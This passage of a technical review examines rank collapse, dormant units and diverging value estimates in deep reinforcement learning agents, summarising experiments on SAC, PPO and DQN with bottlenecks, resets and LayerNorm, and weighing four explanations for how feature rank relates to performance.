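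The correlation between rank and score depends partly on which agents are compared, because many settings affect rank and score in different ways. Suppose a poorly chosen learning rate lowers both rank and score in ReLU agents. Rank then predicts score among those agents. Adding tanh agents, which tend to have much higher ranks, weakens the correlation if they score no better, even though the effect of rank on any one agent has not changed.

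The correlation also changes during training, because srank drops early, recovers and sometimes collapses again. According to Gulcehre's team, the agent learns simple behaviour during the early drop and more complex behaviour during the recovery. The late collapse often comes with a falling score, because the network can no longer fit its targets. An agent with a low srank may therefore have just started learning, or it may be failing.

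These results make srank a poor way to choose between offline agents trained with different settings, but severe collapse could still hurt performance. If rank matters only when it is very low, a sweep in which most agents have enough rank will show little correlation between rank and performance.

### Dormant units and diverging values

In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to separate feature collapse from unlimited growth in value estimates, two faults that often occur together. They trained SAC and TD3 agents on five simulated robots in 612 runs, with update-to-data ratios from 2 to 16. The critics had hidden layers of 2,048 units and no normalisation. They stopped a run and counted it as diverged if the critic's loss exceeded 10⁸, if the average size of its value estimates, |Q|, exceeded 10⁶, or if either became non-finite.

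This is a stress test. With standard layers of 256 units and smaller batches, none of 24 SAC runs on the Walker2d robot diverged within 40,000 steps, even at a ratio of 16.

The table gives median results for SAC after at most 30,000 steps. A unit counts as dormant if it outputs zero on the whole test batch. Rank is the entropy-based effective rank.

| Robot and update-to-data ratio | Runs that diverged | Dormant units | Rank lost since its peak | Rank lost after learning began |
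|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 16 | 0 of 32 | 78% | 69% | 5% |
| Walker2d, 2 | 0 of 8 | 82% | 72% | 14% |
| Walker2d, 16 | 10 of 10 | 82% | 85% | 43% |
| Ant, 2 | 0 of 6 | 51% | 87% | 61% |
| Ant, 16 | 8 of 8 | 51% | 100% | 95% |

Dormancy is a very poor predictor of divergence here. On Walker2d, 82 per cent of units were dormant both at the ratio where no run diverged and at the ratio where every run did. The HalfCheetah critics kept learning with more than three quarters of their units dormant. In seven runs extended to 60,000 steps at a ratio of 16, the median return rose from about 25 (averaged over steps 20,000 to 30,000) to 426 at the end.

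The last two columns differ because the untrained network usually has the highest rank. In one set of HalfCheetah runs, the median rank was 415 before training, fell to 120 by the next measurement, and changed little after that. An untrained network's features are random, so they can have a high rank without containing useful information about values. Losing most of that rank at the start of training is therefore not necessarily a problem.

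#### Predicting which runs diverge

At a ratio of 4, about half of the Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs diverged within 80,000 steps, although the runs on each robot differed only in their random seed. Bu and colleagues asked whether measurements in the first 15,000 steps could predict which runs would diverge. Their main signal is the growth rate of |Q|, which they compute as the slope of log₁₀|Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000.

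They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen run that diverged has a higher predicted risk than one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Measurement at 15,000 steps | AUC, Walker2d | AUC, Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Rank lost after learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Dormant fraction | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The AUCs below 0.5 for dormancy are a side effect of fitting the prediction on all the other runs. Without fitting, dormancy had an AUC of 0.53 on Walker2d and 0.43 on Ant, both about chance.

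The middle row complicates the claim in the paper's title, because the rank lost after learning began predicted divergence about as well as the growth of |Q| did. The two were also correlated (0.59 on Walker2d and 0.95 on Ant). To see which came first, the researchers examined 24 diverging runs at higher ratios in finer detail. The rank departed from its earlier level in only 14 of them, a median of 500 steps after |Q| did. Since they measured only every 500 steps and the delay varied widely between runs, the order remains unclear.

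The HalfCheetah runs cannot establish whether collapse causes poor performance, because their critics lost little rank after learning began. They show that an agent can keep learning despite dormant units and an initial drop in rank, but it is less clear whether it can do so after a large later drop. Ant critics at a ratio of 2 lost 61 per cent of their rank without diverging within 30,000 steps, but they did not necessarily learn well. At a ratio of 4, no Ant run had a positive return within 80,000 steps, whether or not it diverged.

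Growth in Q-values can also reverse. In three Ant runs that continued to 200,000 steps, |Q| passed 10,000 and later fell more than tenfold.

Predicting divergence is also different from predicting a poor score. On Walker2d, the growth rate of |Q| was almost uncorrelated with a run's best return, and the runs that diverged had a slightly higher median best return (486) than the others (424). The diverged runs ended when they diverged, so we don't know how their scores would have developed. One HalfCheetah run suggests that growing values can hurt the score. Of four runs that continued to 200,000 steps, it was the only one in which |Q| exceeded 1,000, and its return fell from a best of 932 to −354. The other three finished at or near their best.

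The prediction has some practical use. Stopping Walker2d runs early when |Q| grew too fast saved 9.9 per cent of the computation on held-out runs, or about 444,000 environment steps. A rule based on the later loss of rank saved almost as much, 438,000 steps, while a rule based on dormancy wasted 261,000. No TD3 runs diverged at ratios of 4 and 8. At 16, the growth rate's success in predicting divergence on Walker2d could have been due to chance.

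#### Resets and LayerNorm

The HalfCheetah critics kept learning, but their condition may still have been harmful. Bu and colleagues also ran HalfCheetah with resets, which gave both critics and their target networks new random weights and cleared the critic optimiser's memory. They reset whenever more than 10 per cent of units were dormant, waiting at least 8,000 steps between resets. Dormancy was so common that they were in effect resetting every 8,000 steps.

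After 60,000 steps, the median return was 1,229 with resets and 506 without, and the agent with resets was ahead in all six pairs of runs. The advantage was smaller over the whole period from step 20,000 to step 60,000, because the return drops after each reset. The medians for that period were 376 with resets and 282 without, a difference that chance could explain.

The collapsed critics could thus have learned faster, but dormancy may not have been what slowed them. A reset revives dormant units but also removes large weights and any overfitting to the critic's earliest data. Reviving only the dormant units would be a better test of whether dormancy slows learning.

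LayerNorm reduced collapse but lowered the score in stable runs. On Walker2d at a ratio of 4, 17 of 32 runs with plain critics diverged, and none did with LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the values also grew more slowly, hardly any units were dormant, and the critics lost 5 per cent of their rank after learning began, compared with 25 per cent for plain critics. But in the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, the median return over the last 10,000 steps was 85 with LayerNorm and 252 without.

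Healthier features went with a lower score. The runs were short, so a slower-learning but stable critic might overtake the plain one later. The experiment also cannot show which improvement stopped the divergence, because LayerNorm reduced dormancy, rank loss and the growth of |Q| all at once.

### Features confined to a few directions

If low rank were harmful in itself, an agent that had only a few directions to work with from the start should perform badly. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, tested this by placing a bottleneck between the encoder and the output layers:

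h = Bᵀz

The vector z contains the encoder's D outputs, and h contains the k numbers that the later layers receive. The matrix B has k perpendicular columns of length 1. The researchers choose it at random and never train it.

The experiments used DQN, PQN and PPO agents with bottlenecks of different sizes. For each Atari game and simulated robot, the table gives one size that was too small to match the same agent without a bottleneck and one that was large enough. The encoder had 512 outputs on Atari and 256 on the robots.

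| Task | Too small | Large enough |
|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk (Atari) | 1 | 2 |
| Battle Zone (Atari) | 4 | 8 |
| Name This Game (Atari) | 8 | 64 |
| Phoenix (Atari) | 8 | 128 |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 8 | 128 |
| Reacher (robot) | 2 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 4 | 14 |
| Pusher (robot) | 2 | 16 |
| Humanoid (robot) | 6 | 18 |

Two directions were enough in two simpler control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm. A measured rank far below the layer's width is therefore not necessarily a problem, and how low it can go without hurting performance depends on the task.

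The result for Double Dunk is less impressive than it looks. In the Atari experiments, LayerNorm follows the projection and subtracts the mean of the k numbers. When k = 1, the result is always 0, so the agent cannot tell states apart. When k = 2, LayerNorm turns almost every pair into (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If so little information is enough to match the usual agent, that agent has probably learned a very simple strategy.

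Todorov and Sabatelli also prove that the bottleneck need not prevent the network from representing the optimal values exactly. They assume that these values are a linear function of some features, V*(s) = Θφ(s), where the matrix Θ has rank r, and that k is at least r. The proof writes Θ as the product of two matrices with inner dimension r, which fits within the bottleneck.

The theorem does not explain the sizes in the table. Θ has one row per output, so r is at most 1 for a single state value and at most 6 for the action values in Q*bert, which has six actions. Eight directions should therefore be enough for Q*bert, yet the agent did worse with eight than without a bottleneck. Either the assumption fails or learning requires more directions than representing the final values. The second would fit the earlier point that a feature can be perfect for one policy and useless once the policy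 changes.

A second part of the theorem concerns training. If W is the encoder's last layer of weights, only the product A = BᵀW affects the output. A gradient step of size α changes it to

A − α(BᵀB)∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to A. Because B's columns are perpendicular and have length 1, BᵀB is the identity, and A changes exactly as the weights of an ordinary layer with k units would. Confining the features by design thus amounts to using a narrower layer. The encoder can still change what it puts into each of the k directions. A collapsed network may be unable to do that, for example because its units have died.

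Performance depends on more than the number of directions. On Humanoid with k = 8, a random projection without perpendicular columns made the features grow rapidly and lowered the score, even though the number of dimensions was the same.

Training B along with the rest of the network helped slightly on Humanoid when the bottleneck was small. On Phoenix with a large bottleneck, performance collapsed and the effective rank fell sharply at the same time. With a fixed B of the same size, the agent kept a high rank and learned normally. Todorov and Sabatelli note that the agents without a bottleneck learned well despite a comparatively low rank. The sharp fall on Phoenix is thus a better sign of poor performance than a low rank alone, but the experiment does not show whether the fall caused the failure.

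### Four explanations compared

The simplest explanation, that low rank directly causes low scores, fits only some of the evidence. It fits the collapsed PPO policies, whose features were zero in every state. It does not explain why LayerNorm preserved the rank on Walker2d but lowered the return, or why the DR3 penalty lowered REM's srank while improving its score. If it were correct, we would also expect a more consistent correlation between rank and score than Gulcehre and colleagues found.

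Collapse may also be a symptom of diverging values in some cases, but divergence does not seem to explain all of them. On Walker2d and Ant, rank loss and value growth were closely linked and appeared at about the same time. But on HalfCheetah, most units went dormant while |Q| was only in the hundreds. In games with rare rewards, the features shrink because the targets stay near zero, which is the opposite of divergence. PPO's actor can also collapse, even though it does not estimate values.

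Low rank might also be useful compression, where the network discards differences that do not matter for the task. This fits the bottleneck results and BEER's lower feature rank in Lunar Lander, and may also describe the initial drop on HalfCheetah. But useful compression cannot explain why the features in Kumar and colleagues' grid world could no longer fit the optimal values, or why PPO stopped collapsing when PFO kept its features from degrading.

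Most of the evidence fits the explanation that low rank hurts performance only below a threshold that depends on the task. An agent could lose many feature directions without any effect on its score, as long as it kept the ones it needs. This would explain why rank and score are correlated among agents with severely collapsed features but not across a broad range of settings.

A threshold on rank does not explain why resets improved performance on HalfCheetah. The critics there still had a rank of about 120, while PPO needed at most 14 directions on the same robot. SAC may need more directions than PPO, but resets may also help for reasons unrelated to rank.

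The threshold explanation is also hard to refute unless someone measures the threshold independently, because one can explain any successful low-rank agent by assuming a lower threshold. One could test the explanation with bottlenecks by finding the smallest k that works for a given agent and task, then checking whether the same agent without a bottleneck starts to fail when its rank drops below k.
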